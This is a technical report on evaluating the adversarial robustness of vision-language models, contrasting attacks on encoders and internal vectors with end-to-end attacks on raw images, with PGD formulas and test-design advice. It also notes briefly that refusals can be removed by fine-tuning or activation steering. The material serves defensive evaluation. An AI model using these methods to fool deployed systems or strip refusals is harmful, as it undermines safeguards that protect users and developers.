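# Evaluating adversarial robustness: attacks on components compared with attacks on the whole system's input

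## The stages of a multimodal system and the three choices in an attack

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system keeps giving correct outputs when someone alters its input to make it fail. Much of the research developed around image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The evaluator of a classifier has one network to attack and one label to check. In a multimodal system, which takes in images or sound as well as text, a photograph passes through several steps of ordinary software and usually two or more learned models before an answer appears. An evaluator can disturb the data at any of these stages, so two competent evaluators can test the same product and reach different verdicts.

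### From the file to the answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, can take as input a photograph of a red bus and the question "What colour is the bus?" *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model. It is old by now, but its design is one of the simplest of its kind, and many later models follow the same plan.

The photograph arrives as a compressed file. Software decodes it into a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. A resizing step shrinks the grid and crops or pads it to a square of 336 by 336 pixels, the input size the next stage requires. Normalisation then subtracts a fixed mean from each colour value and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. Together, these steps are called preprocessing, which covers everything that happens before the first learned model.

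That first learned model is the encoder, which turns the preprocessed image into vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. CLIP cuts the square into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The language model cannot use these vectors directly, so a projector, here a small two-layer network, converts each one to the length of the language model's word vectors, which is 5,120 in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes.

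The converted vectors then go into the language model's context next to the question, and the model processes them like the vectors of any other token (a word or a piece of one). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) also describes this arrangement for Qwen2.5-VL, a later model family from Alibaba. The language model then writes its answer, "Red", one token at a time.

Anything that passes from one stage to the next inside the system is an intermediate representation. The resized square is one, the 576 encoder vectors are another, and so are the projected vectors. In symbols, the whole system is

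f(x) = h(e(p(x))),

where x is the raw input, p the preprocessing, e the encoder and h the rest, from the projector to the finished answer. The question enters h too, but it stays fixed during a test of the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FusionAudit*, an auditing method for vision-language models, fix it for this reason: they want to separate weaknesses in the handling of images from weaknesses to cleverly worded text.

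The boundary between e and h is partly a convention. In *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) count the projector as part of the encoder because, in the deployments they study, both run on the user's device while the language model runs in the cloud. The encoder's output can also be defined in more than one way. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the original LLaVA, considers features from before and after the encoder's last layer. An evaluator who attacks the encoder should record exactly which values the language model receives, because an attack on a neighbouring layer has a slightly different target.

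The notation fits newer models even less well. Qwen3-VL still has three modules, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), but it accepts images of varying size, and its counterpart to the projector merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one. The number of visual tokens therefore depends on the image. *VTCBench* (2025) gives 784 for a picture of 896 by 896 pixels. The model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the internal state of the language model's first three layers, a technique called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which current models do something similar. For such models, e(p(x)) has to stand for every set of vectors that leaves the encoder, because a loss on the main set alone ignores the others.

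In early-fusion models, image and text share the same network blocks from the first layer, so there may be no natural boundary between e and h. The simple picture also doesn't fit encoders that replace their vectors with entries from a finite codebook, or chains in which one model's output becomes another model's input.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to the data x to cause a failure. If the failure occurs, the altered input, x + δ, is an adversarial example. The size of δ must be limited, because otherwise the attacker could replace the original input with a different one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, defines this limit, called the perturbation budget, as a small maximum distance ε between the original and altered inputs.

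For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single colour value, which must stay within a budget ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every value in the image can change by that much at once. Carlini and colleagues admit that such bounds match real threats poorly, but argue that the bounds are well-defined and that a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

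A budget is meaningful only if the stage it applies to is specified. A limit of 8/255 allows a different change to a phone photograph of twelve million pixels than to the 336-pixel square, and a limit in pixel values has no meaning for encoder vectors. In their attack on vectors in transit, Zhang and colleagues instead cap the share of vectors the attacker may alter, normally at 10%, and set no separate limit on how far each one moves.

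An evaluation should also state what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or none, perhaps only the ability to send queries, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between. These labels become ambiguous when a system has several parts. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, describe an attacker with full access to the vision encoder as white-box, while *VEAttack* (2025), which also attacks through the vision encoder, calls its setting grey-box. Both labels are defensible because complete knowledge of the encoder e is partial knowledge of the whole system f, but comparing the two papers by label would mislead a reader. It is safer to list the stages whose internals the attacker knows.

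What an attacker knows about a system is also separate from what the attacker can change. Zhang and colleagues imagine an interceptor who has no access to either model, which makes the attack black-box, but who can change data partway through the system. Someone who uploads a picture to a chatbot built on an open model can inspect every weight but can change only the picture.

Carlini and colleagues want the test to include adaptive attacks, whatever access the attacker has. These attacks are designed with knowledge of the defence in place, which for a multimodal system includes knowledge of the preprocessing.

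Evaluations usually report the outcome of an attack with two numbers. Robust accuracy is the share of all test examples that the system still answers correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. If a system answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and an attack makes it fail on 600 of those, the attack success rate is 75% and the robust accuracy is 20%. A weaker system that starts with 400 correct answers and loses 200 of them also has a robust accuracy of 20%, but the attack success rate is 50%. Both calculations assume that questions the system got wrong before the attack stay wrong under attack. Readers need to know the accuracy before the attack to interpret either number.

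Definitions of success also vary. In *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024) count an attack as successful only if the model produces the label the attacker chose. Such targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, which aim at no particular wrong answer. For their untargeted attacks, Zini and colleagues count a success when the description of the altered image differs in meaning from the description of the original, whether or not the original description was correct. Figures based on these two definitions cannot be compared directly.

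### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks on images search for a harmful δ using projected gradient descent (PGD) or a close relative. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed PGD as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The attacker first chooses a loss function L, whose value rises as the system moves towards failure, and then proceeds as follows.

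1. Add random noise within the budget to the photograph.
2. Run the result through the network and compute L.
3. Work backwards through the network to obtain the gradient, which gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that would raise L.
4. Move every value by a small fixed step α in that direction.
5. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid range of 0 to 255.
6. Return to step 2 with the new image.

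As a formula, with Π for the pulling back in step 5:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ))]

If an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 and moves it by 2 per step, in units of 1/255, a value that starts at its original 120 and is always pushed upwards reaches 128 after four steps and stays there. The pixel attacks in *FusionAudit*, by Zhang and colleagues, take 40 steps. Because the loss has many separate peaks, careful evaluators also repeat the search from several random starts and keep the result that is worst for the model.

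A PGD run can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but it can't rule failures out, because the search may be too short or get stuck. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps as a check. If the attack success rate goes up, the first search was too short.

The six steps do not specify what L is or at which stage of the system the attacker computes it. This is one of three choices the attacker makes.

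### Intervention, objective and measurement points

The intervention point is the stage where the attacker makes a change, such as the photograph or the encoder's vectors. The objective point is the stage whose output goes into the loss function. The measurement point is the stage where the evaluator judges whether the attack succeeded. From here on, "component attack" means an attack with at least one of these points inside the system. An evaluator who uses the term should always state which points those are.

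Two attacks in *FusionAudit* show the objective point varying by itself. Both change pixels within 8/255, and both take their score from the final answer. Vis-PGD makes the encoder's output as unlike the original output as it can, by minimising the cosine similarity between the two:

minimise over δ: cos( e(p(x + δ)), e(p(x)) )

End-PGD works on the final output. It makes the correct answer y improbable, token by token, feeding the model the correct earlier tokens each time:

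maximise over δ: −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x + δ, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The question appears in the loss for End-PGD and is absent from the loss for Vis-PGD.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) sorts existing attacks into "end-to-end" and "encoder-based" by where they compute the loss. Carlini and colleagues instead use "end-to-end" to describe the attacker's access to the whole defence. What counts as end-to-end also depends on the system. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) reports end-to-end attacks on models that output an embedding for classification or search, with no language model afterwards. This report uses the term more narrowly, for an attack that changes the raw input and computes both its loss and its score on the final output.

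The objective and the measurement can share a stage and still differ. End-PGD lowers the probability of the word "red", while the evaluator checks whether the written answer is wrong, and the probability can fall a long way before the answer changes. Scoring is easiest when answers are short. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with an instruction to reply in a single word or phrase, so comparing strings is often enough. For captions and free answers, *XSPA* (2026) points out that matching words misses changes of meaning, and it uses a language model as judge instead. The judge then becomes part of the measurement. *Grounding-Driven Attack* gives its judge the clean image and the model's output but not the altered image, so that the perturbation cannot mislead the judge as well.

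Some tests have no objective point because they need no loss function. For example, the audit in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), which mainly targets image encoders, includes naturally difficult photographs and pictures with misleading text. The table shows where the four most common kinds of test fit.

| Test | Intervention point | Objective point | Measurement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end attack | Raw input x | Final output f(x) | Final answer |
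| Encoder-level attack | Raw input x | Encoder output e(p(x)) | Usually the final answer |
| Direct representation attack | An intermediate representation, such as e(p(x)) | Usually a later output; sometimes none | Usually the final answer |
| Component tested and scored alone | The component's input | The component's output, if there is a loss | The component's output |

### Four tests on one photograph

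In the red bus example, an end-to-end attack searches for a picture within 8/255 of the photograph that makes LLaVA-1.5 answer this question with anything but "red". If the search succeeds, anyone who can submit that picture can cause that error. But the search targets only this question, so the same picture may not change the answer to "How many people are waiting?"

An encoder-level attack pushes the 576 vectors away from their original values without regard to the question. If the vectors move a great deal and the answer is still "red", the evaluator has learned only that this disturbance does not change this answer. Another picture within the same budget might still produce "blue" by moving the vectors less but in a direction to which the language model is sensitive. If the answer does change, the result counts against the whole system just as an end-to-end success would, because the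 attacker altered only the photograph and the final answer was wrong.

In a direct representation attack, the evaluator leaves the photograph unchanged and alters the vectors directly, for instance by reversing the sign of 57 of the 576, just under a tenth. If the system then answers wrongly, someone with access to the link between device and cloud could cause the same error. There may be no photograph of a bus that produces the altered vectors, so the result is not yet evidence that someone who can only upload pictures could cause the error.

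To test the encoder alone, the evaluator removes the language model, has CLIP choose between the captions "a red bus" and "a blue bus", and alters the photograph until the choice flips. This shows a weakness in CLIP, which matters directly if the product is an image search built on CLIP. For LLaVA-1.5, it is a reason to test further, because CLIP compares the captions with a single summary vector for the whole picture, and the language model in LLaVA-1.5 receives the 576 patch vectors instead. Iablochnikov and Rogachev train adversarial patches (small, sticker-like areas of altered pixels) against CLIP, score them on CLIP, and then test them on LLaVA-1.5 as well.

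## Why attacks on a representation and attacks on the input can disagree

Altered vectors can make LLaVA-1.5 answer wrongly, as in the sign-reversal test on the red bus. Whether a photograph could cause the same error depends on which vectors the encoder can produce from the photographs an attacker is allowed to submit.

### The reachable set and the ball

Let z = e(p(x)) be the clean representation, the one that the unaltered photograph x produces. The reachable set contains every representation that some allowed photograph produces:

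R = { e(p(x + δ)) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) studies this set at the last layer of a classifier and calls it the adversarial polytope. In a network of several layers the set isn't convex, so a straight line between two reachable points can pass through points that no input produces. This makes the set hard to search or to describe exactly.

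A direct representation attack with a norm bound searches a simpler set, the ball of radius r around the clean representation:

B = { z′ : ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ r }

An encoder amplifies some changes to its input and suppresses others, so the reachable set, unlike the ball, is generally wider in some directions than in others.

For example, an encoder might take two inputs and multiply the first by 10 and the second by 0.1. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the reachable set is a long, thin rectangle that extends 1.0 to either side of the clean representation along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. An attacker who can instead change each coordinate of the representation by up to 0.2 can reach any point in a square, which is a ball when distance means the largest change to any coordinate.

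The encoder's output goes to one of two heads, where a head is the part of the system after the encoder. Each head uses a single coordinate and has a margin, which is the distance that coordinate can move before the answer becomes wrong.

| Head | Margin | Largest shift by input attack | Largest shift by representation attack | Falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the second coordinate | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | Representation attack only |
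| Reads the first coordinate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Input attack only |

If users of the product can change only its input, the representation attack gives a false alarm for the head that reads the second coordinate. For the other head, it misses a real vulnerability, which is the more dangerous mistake.

No single radius r gives the right verdict on both heads. The head that reads the second coordinate passes only if r is below 0.1, and the head that reads the first fails only if r is above 0.5. Separate budgets of 1.0 for the first coordinate and 0.01 for the second would match the reachable set exactly, but only because this encoder handles its coordinates separately and treats every input alike. In a real encoder, the directions that are stretched most mix thousands of coordinates and change from one photograph to the next.

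### When a result carries over to inputs

Suppose an evaluator has proved that no vector in the ball makes the head fail. If the ball contains the whole reachable set, the proof also covers every allowed input. If part of the reachable set lies outside the ball, inputs that lead there may still cause failures. When the ball lies entirely inside the reachable set, each failure found in the ball has an allowed input that reproduces it. In the two-coordinate example, neither set contains the other, so the evaluator needs further work to tell whether a proof about the ball or a failure found in it also applies to allowed inputs.

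Instead of a ball, Wong and Kolter compute a convex region around the reachable set from the network's weights and check the worst case over that region. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, they prove that the test error stays below 5.8% under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel value. The method can't miss an adversarial image within this limit, but it can flag a harmless one because the region also includes activations that no input produces.

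A simpler guarantee comes from the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function can magnify differences between its inputs. The encoder and preprocessing together have Lipschitz constant L if

‖e(p(x)) − e(p(x′))‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. An input change of size at most ε then moves the representation by at most Lε, so the ball contains the reachable set whenever

Lε ≤ r.

Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, use the same inequality in the other direction to show that if no change smaller than R_z to the representation alters the prediction, then no change smaller than R_z/L to the input does. (Their theorem defines L for the classifier that follows the encoder, but their proof correctly uses it for the encoder.) They call a guarantee for the later stages alone "frustratingly useless", because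 attackers usually alter the image.

For the calculation to be correct, L has to cover every step between the attacker's change and the representation, including normalisation. Dividing by 0.25, for example, multiplies L by four. The two distances also have to match the ones used to calculate L. A 336 by 336 image has 338,688 colour values, so a budget of 8/255 per value allows a Euclidean distance of up to about 18.3, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. If L is Euclidean, ε should be about 18.3 rather than 8/255.

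### Why the Lipschitz guarantee is usually loose

The encoder in the example has L = 10, so the guarantee requires a ball of radius 1.0. The head that reads the second coordinate fails at that radius, although no allowed input moves that coordinate by more than 0.01. The guarantee covers this head for input changes up to 0.1/10 = 0.01, but the head actually withstands input changes up to 0.1/0.1 = 1.0. The guarantee is too cautious by a factor of 100, even though L is exact, because L measures the direction the encoder amplifies most and the guarantee applies it to every direction. Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by building their encoder from layers that amplify all directions equally, which an evaluator who receives a finished product can't do.

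For real networks, L is rarely known exactly. A simple estimate multiplies the constants of the individual layers, which assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is always the direction the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, describes the result as typically far too pessimistic. For one small network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a layer product of 997.54 and a more careful upper bound of 406.72, while the largest observed magnification was 27.93. The gap grows as networks get larger. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) puts the upper and lower bounds for ResNet50, an image classifier of ordinary size, about 40 orders of magnitude apart, and argues that the lower bound is much closer to the network's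 real behaviour. With an upper bound like that, the ball would have to be so large that practically any head would fail somewhere inside it.

LLaVA-1.5 uses transformers both to encode images and to write answers, and this type of network adds another difficulty. Its attention layers compute weights from the input and then apply them to that same input, so the magnification has no upper limit over all possible inputs. The containment argument needs only a local constant, which *CertViT* (2023) defines over the inputs within ε of x. A finite local constant normally exists because colour values have a limited range, but it is hard to find a bound on it small enough to be useful. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older kind of image model.

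*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image to derive a statistical limit on how much an attack within a given input budget can change the image's embedding. It does this for three encoders, CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. This is much closer to what an evaluator of multimodal systems needs, but the guarantee applies to the smoothed version of the encoder. By default, it also covers only the single embedding of the whole image, not the patch vectors that LLaVA-1.5 uses.

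### A failed attack is not a proof

The containment argument starts from a proof that the ball contains no failures, but most evaluations have only a search that found none. If an evaluator runs PGD on the encoder's vectors within radius r and sees no wrong answers, the search may still have missed a failure inside the ball, and allowed inputs may still produce vectors outside it. A longer search reduces only the first risk.

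Exact proofs of robustness are rarely available for networks of practical size. Brau and colleagues point out that complete verification, which either proves robustness or produces a counterexample, is NP-complete for common ReLU networks, so no known method stays fast as they grow. They also describe many defences that withstood known attacks until stronger or simply better-tuned ones broke them. When an attack fails, the evaluator should report the attack, its settings and the number of examples tested, and should not describe the system as robust within the tested budget.

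Containment is easier to refute than to prove. The evaluator can run a few encoder-level attacks on the photograph and record how far the vectors move. If any allowed photograph moves them by more than r, the ball doesn't contain the reachable set, so finding no successful attack inside the ball doesn't show that the system is robust to altered photographs. If none does, containment remains unproven, because a better attack might have moved the vectors further.

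### Vectors that no input produces

A failure found inside the ball also needs checking, because there may be no image that produces most of the points in the ball. LLaVA-1.5 computes 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 589,824 numbers in total, from an image of 338,688 colour values. The outputs of a smooth function can't fill a space that has more dimensions than its input, so a point picked at random from the ball is almost certainly one that no image produces exactly.

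*Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (2024) claims that in computer vision most very small changes to a representation correspond to real inputs, whereas language models have a lot of "dead space" that no text reaches. The claim about images is plausible for a summary vector with far fewer dimensions than the image, but it can't be literally true of LLaVA-1.5's patch vectors.

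For text, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that activation steering almost surely puts a language model in an internal state that no prompt can produce. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal state to change its behaviour, for instance to stop it from refusing requests. Prompts are sequences of separate tokens, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered state almost surely misses them all. Even if someone constructs the vector to hit one of these points, the match almost surely breaks at the next token. The paper concludes that successful steering isn't evidence that a prompt could have the same effect.

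Their theorem is about exact matches, but an attacker only needs a reachable vector close enough to the failing one to cause the same wrong answer. Requiring exact matches in a security test would also rule out nearly every vector in the ball, because image files store colours as whole numbers and each photograph therefore has only finitely many altered versions. Mishra and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to whether a near match would work. On three open models, they tried to recover a prompt from the steered states and found no match, and prompts assembled from the nearest tokens didn't reproduce the steered responses. This is reasonable evidence for those cases, but not a proof.

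### Feature space and problem space

Researchers who study attacks on malware detectors met this problem early, because a detector's features can be far removed from the program itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the most complete account. The problem space contains the real objects, such as Android apps, and a feature mapping φ turns each object into a vector in the feature space. In the terms used for multimodal systems, φ corresponds to e(p(·)), and a feature-space attack is a direct representation attack.

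The attacked detector, DREBIN, represents an app as a list of features, such as its permissions, web addresses and code components. An attacker can easily calculate which entries to change so that malware looks harmless, but then has to build a working app with exactly those entries. This is called the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it arises because φ, which maps apps to lists, has no inverse that would produce the app.

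Building the app usually changes more than the attacker wanted. A new function call, for example, needs valid parameters and imported code, and these add features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features, η. If T is the modification and δ* the intended change to the features x, the result is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η,

where z is now the original app. The side effects follow no gradient, so they can help the attack or ruin it.

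The modified object also has to satisfy four kinds of constraint. The table sets their Android attack beside an attack on a photograph.

| Constraint | Android app | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Add code taken from harmless apps, remove nothing | Change colour values within the budget, in whole numbers from 0 to 255 |
| Preserved semantics | The malware still does the same thing when it runs | The bus is still red, so "red" is still the right answer |
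| Plausibility | The app looks and works like a normal one | The picture looks ordinary |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Tools that strip out unused code leave the additions in place | The effect survives decoding, resizing and compression |

Papers on images often state only a perturbation budget. In the image attack that Pierazzi and colleagues use as their example, the norm bound enforces both semantics and plausibility, and the attack doesn't explicitly consider preprocessing. Their formal definition of the preprocessing constraint requires preprocessing to leave the object unchanged, which is too strict for photographs because resizing changes nearly all of them. An image attack only needs the model's answer to still be wrong after preprocessing.

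### When a real attack exists

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when a feature-space attack has a real counterpart. They write Ω for the limits on changes to the features, which must follow from the constraints on real objects. A real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within Ω. This is because Ω is no stricter than the constraints on the objects, so it permits the feature vector of every valid modified object, and a successful object always gives a successful vector. This necessary condition becomes sufficient if the attacker also knows, for every feature change that Ω permits, a valid modification that produces exactly that change.

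Both theorems rely on containment. The necessary condition works because the region Ω contains every reachable representation, and the sufficient condition also requires that every representation in Ω be reachable. A region whose radius was chosen for convenience has neither property. In the two-coordinate example, the head that reads the first coordinate withstands every representation attack within 0.2, but an input attack still succeeds against it, so it would be a mistake to cite the first theorem as evidence that this head is robust.

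The Android experiments show the same mistake in practice. Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN, spreads its weights over many features so that an attacker has to change more of them, and its original evaluation measured the attacker's effort by the size of the change to the features. But transplanting code from a harmless app adds many features with little effort, in most cases in less than 100 seconds. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both detectors with every app that their transplanting tool processed without an error. This 100% rate excludes the apps on which the tool failed, which made up between 10.5% and 26.7% of the total, depending on the setting. Even with those exclusions, the result shows that a limit on feature changes had overstated Sec-SVM's robustness.

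Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, faced the same inverse problem with three models that judge whether two compiled functions come from the same source code. They inserted instructions into branches that never run, choosing the instructions by searching over the programs themselves. Although the lack of an inverse made the attack laborious, their best untargeted attacks succeeded on 53.89%, 93.81% and 90.62% of the tested functions for the three models.

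### What changes with images

An image encoder has no inverse either, but it is differentiable. The attacker can work backwards from the vectors to the pixels and learn how each colour value should change. This gives the evaluator a direct way to follow up a failing vector z*, by searching for an allowed photograph whose representation comes as close to it as possible:

minimise over δ: ‖e(p(x + δ)) − z*‖, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

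If the resulting photograph also produces the wrong answer, anyone who can submit that photograph can cause the failure. If it doesn't, the failure remains unconfirmed, because another search might have found a photograph that matches the vector more closely. Experiments are needed to settle the separate question of whether training on vectors that no input can produce can still make a system more robust.

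Pierazzi and colleagues list the side effects for images as zero. That is right for an attack that searches over pixels, because it can change each pixel independently and doesn't have to reproduce a feature vector chosen beforehand. It doesn't hold for an attack that begins with a chosen set of patch vectors, because the encoder's attention layers mix information between patches, so changing the pixels of one patch also alters the vectors of others. The distance that remains after the search above is the image counterpart of η.

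Some multimodal systems are closer to the malware case. A tokenizer that replaces each vector with its nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient at that step, and neither does a pipeline that passes a text caption from one model to the next. To attack either system through its input, the attacker has to approximate the gradient or search without one.

### Encoder-level attacks search the same inputs

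An encoder-level attack changes the photograph itself, so every representation it produces is reachable. Its results can still differ from those of an end-to-end attack because the two attacks search the same set of photographs with different loss functions.

An ideal end-to-end attack would try every allowed δ and report any that makes the final answer wrong. An encoder-level attack also returns an allowed δ, so if that δ makes the answer wrong, the ideal attack would have found it too. This holds for every example, so the ideal attack's success rate is always at least as high as the encoder-level attack's, provided both use the same photographs, budget, preprocessing, question and definition of success. If the evaluator reuses one altered photograph for several questions, the end-to-end attack has to optimise for all of them together.

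In the two-coordinate encoder, the encoder-level attack's loss rewards distance, so moving the first coordinate by +1.0 scores the same as moving it by −1.0. If the head makes a mistake only when that coordinate falls, the +1.0 change is useless despite its equal score. An end-to-end loss includes the head, so it also accounts for the direction of the change.

Real end-to-end attacks are weaker than an ideal attack, partly because of the loss function. If a model gives "red" a probability very close to 1, the loss is almost flat and its gradient can be lost to rounding errors. An attack that only makes the word "red" less likely can also achieve that without causing a mistake, because the model may write "crimson", which a sensible judge accepts as correct. An evaluator with limited computing time may also stop the optimisation too early, because each step has to run forwards and backwards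 through the language model.

An encoder-level attack that tries to lower the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered photographs may never change the image if it skips the random noise at the start of PGD. The similarity starts at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero.

In some published experiments, the encoder-level attack causes more failures than the end-to-end attack. If the comparison is fair, the end-to-end search missed failures within its own budget. Suppose the system handles 100 photographs correctly before any attack. The end-to-end attack causes failures on 50 of them and the encoder-level attack on 60, including 15 on which the end-to-end attack did not succeed. The system therefore fails on at least 65 of the 100, and 65% is the figure to report. The evaluator can then restart the end-to-end search from the photographs altered by the encoder-level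 attack, keeping every failure already found, to see whether the number rises.

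## Choosing what to measure from the attacker's access and the claim to be supported

When two tests of the same system disagree, which one counts depends on what the evaluation was meant to show. Carlini and colleagues list three reasons for testing robustness, and the evaluator's reason affects how the test should be designed.

There are three reasons to test adversarial robustness. The first is security. Somebody stands to gain if the system fails, and the test should cover what that person could do. The second is worst-case reliability, which matters even if nobody is attacking. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attack searches for one directly. The third is the scientific question of how far machines still are from people, who read most adversarial images without trouble.

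The same experiment can be useful for one purpose and irrelevant to another. A researcher may learn something about the language model by altering an encoder vector, even if no customer could send that vector to the product.

### From the claim to the three points

An evaluator can work through the choice in this order:

1. State the claim, with the perturbation budget and the result that would refute it.
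2. List every stage from the raw file to the answer.
3. Beside each stage, write what an outsider can alter there directly.
4. Beside each learned model, write whether its weights are public.
5. Pick the intervention, objective and measurement points.

According to Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, a testable claim names a system or component, the behaviour that must hold, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. "The assistant is robust" names only the system. Legal texts rarely supply the missing parts. For example, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness, which someone still has to turn into a number. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model (a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities), a claim about a defence is often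 either impossible or trivial to refute.

The list of stages should include parts that other companies run, such as a hosted text-recognition service. Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to state how limited access to such parts restricts their conclusions. They drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners, who strongly supported 41 of them. The requirement on external parts came from two respondents' comments, too late for anyone to rate it. The ratings show what practitioners find sensible but are weak evidence of what works, because nobody has yet tried the set in a real audit and it is easy to agree that an audit should define its scope.

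NIST provides useful names for the attacker's powers. An attacker with query access can send inputs to the system. An attacker with resource control can change documents or web pages that the system will read later, perhaps on behalf of another user. An attacker with model control can change the model's parameters, through published weights or a fine-tuning service. An attacker may have any of these powers without the others.

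Public weights help attackers even if they can't change them, because they can use the weights to compute gradients. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the evaluator assumes that the attacker knows how the system works. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The encoder's identity is not easy to replace, because a company that swaps its encoder normally has to retrain the components that use its vectors. It is therefore prudent to assume that attackers know which public encoder a product contains.

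The claim largely determines the intervention point, which has to be somewhere the attacker in the claim can write, and the measurement point, which has to be where the harm would occur. It leaves the objective point open, because a real attacker can compute the loss wherever it works best. An evaluator who tries only one loss function therefore restricts the attacker more than the claim does.

### Five claims and their tests

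| Claim | Intervention point | Objective point | Measurement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployed service resists outsiders | The raw input, and any other stage that outsiders can write to | The final output and, as a further attempt, the encoder's output | The final answer |
| An encoder is safe to reuse in many products | The raw input | The encoder's output, then the final output of each sample product | The final answers of several unlike products |
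| An open-weight model resists someone who can edit its internals | The weights and the intermediate representations | The behaviour that the developer wants to prevent | The final answer, with a record of the effort spent |
| A defence helped | The same with and without the defence | Chosen afresh for each version | The same with and without the defence |
| One particular stage is the weak one | The raw input, then single representations | The final output | Each stage in turn, and the final answer |

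The claim that an encoder is "safe to reuse" is the hardest to support when it doesn't name the products, because neither tests on sample products nor a proven limit on the encoder's output is enough to establish it. NIST warns that vulnerabilities in one foundation model, a general model that many developers build on, can affect a wide range of applications. Each application also adds weaknesses of its own. If an encoder-level attack changes the answers of four out of five sample products, the developer of a sixth has good reason to worry. If it changes none, the sixth may still depend on a direction in the vectors that the other five do not use. An evaluator can instead report that the encoder withstood a stated attack in five named products, or prove a limit on how far its output moves and leave each developer to check that limit against the product's own margin.

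Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer gains nothing by tricking it into calling a red bus blue, because they could type the word themselves. A robustness claim about the model has to concern something the person can't easily get otherwise, such as help that the developer trained the model to refuse. NIST describes attacks in which people use their control of the model to remove such refusals by further training. Activation steering can also remove them. A test that alters only photographs and prompts would miss both attacks.

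A norm bound on edits to a model's weights makes little sense when the attacker has a copy of the model, since nothing stops them from making larger edits. The useful measurement is how many training examples and how much computing time the attacker needs to restore the forbidden behaviour, and how much general ability the model loses in the process. A developer can act on a result such as "fine-tuning on 50 examples restored the behaviour".

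To claim that a defence helped, the evaluator has to attack both versions as hard as possible. Suppose an attack succeeds on 70% of examples without the defence and the same attack succeeds on 20% with it. An attack designed to get around the defence then succeeds on 65%. The measured benefit is 5 percentage points, and most of the apparent 50 came from using an attack that didn't suit the defended system.

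Developers often make other changes when they install a defence, so Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a version with those changes but without the defence. If the attack fails there too, it is probably broken, and its failure against the full system is not evidence that the defence works. The evaluator should also report accuracy both with and without an attack, because a filter that rejects suspicious files will reject some honest ones too.

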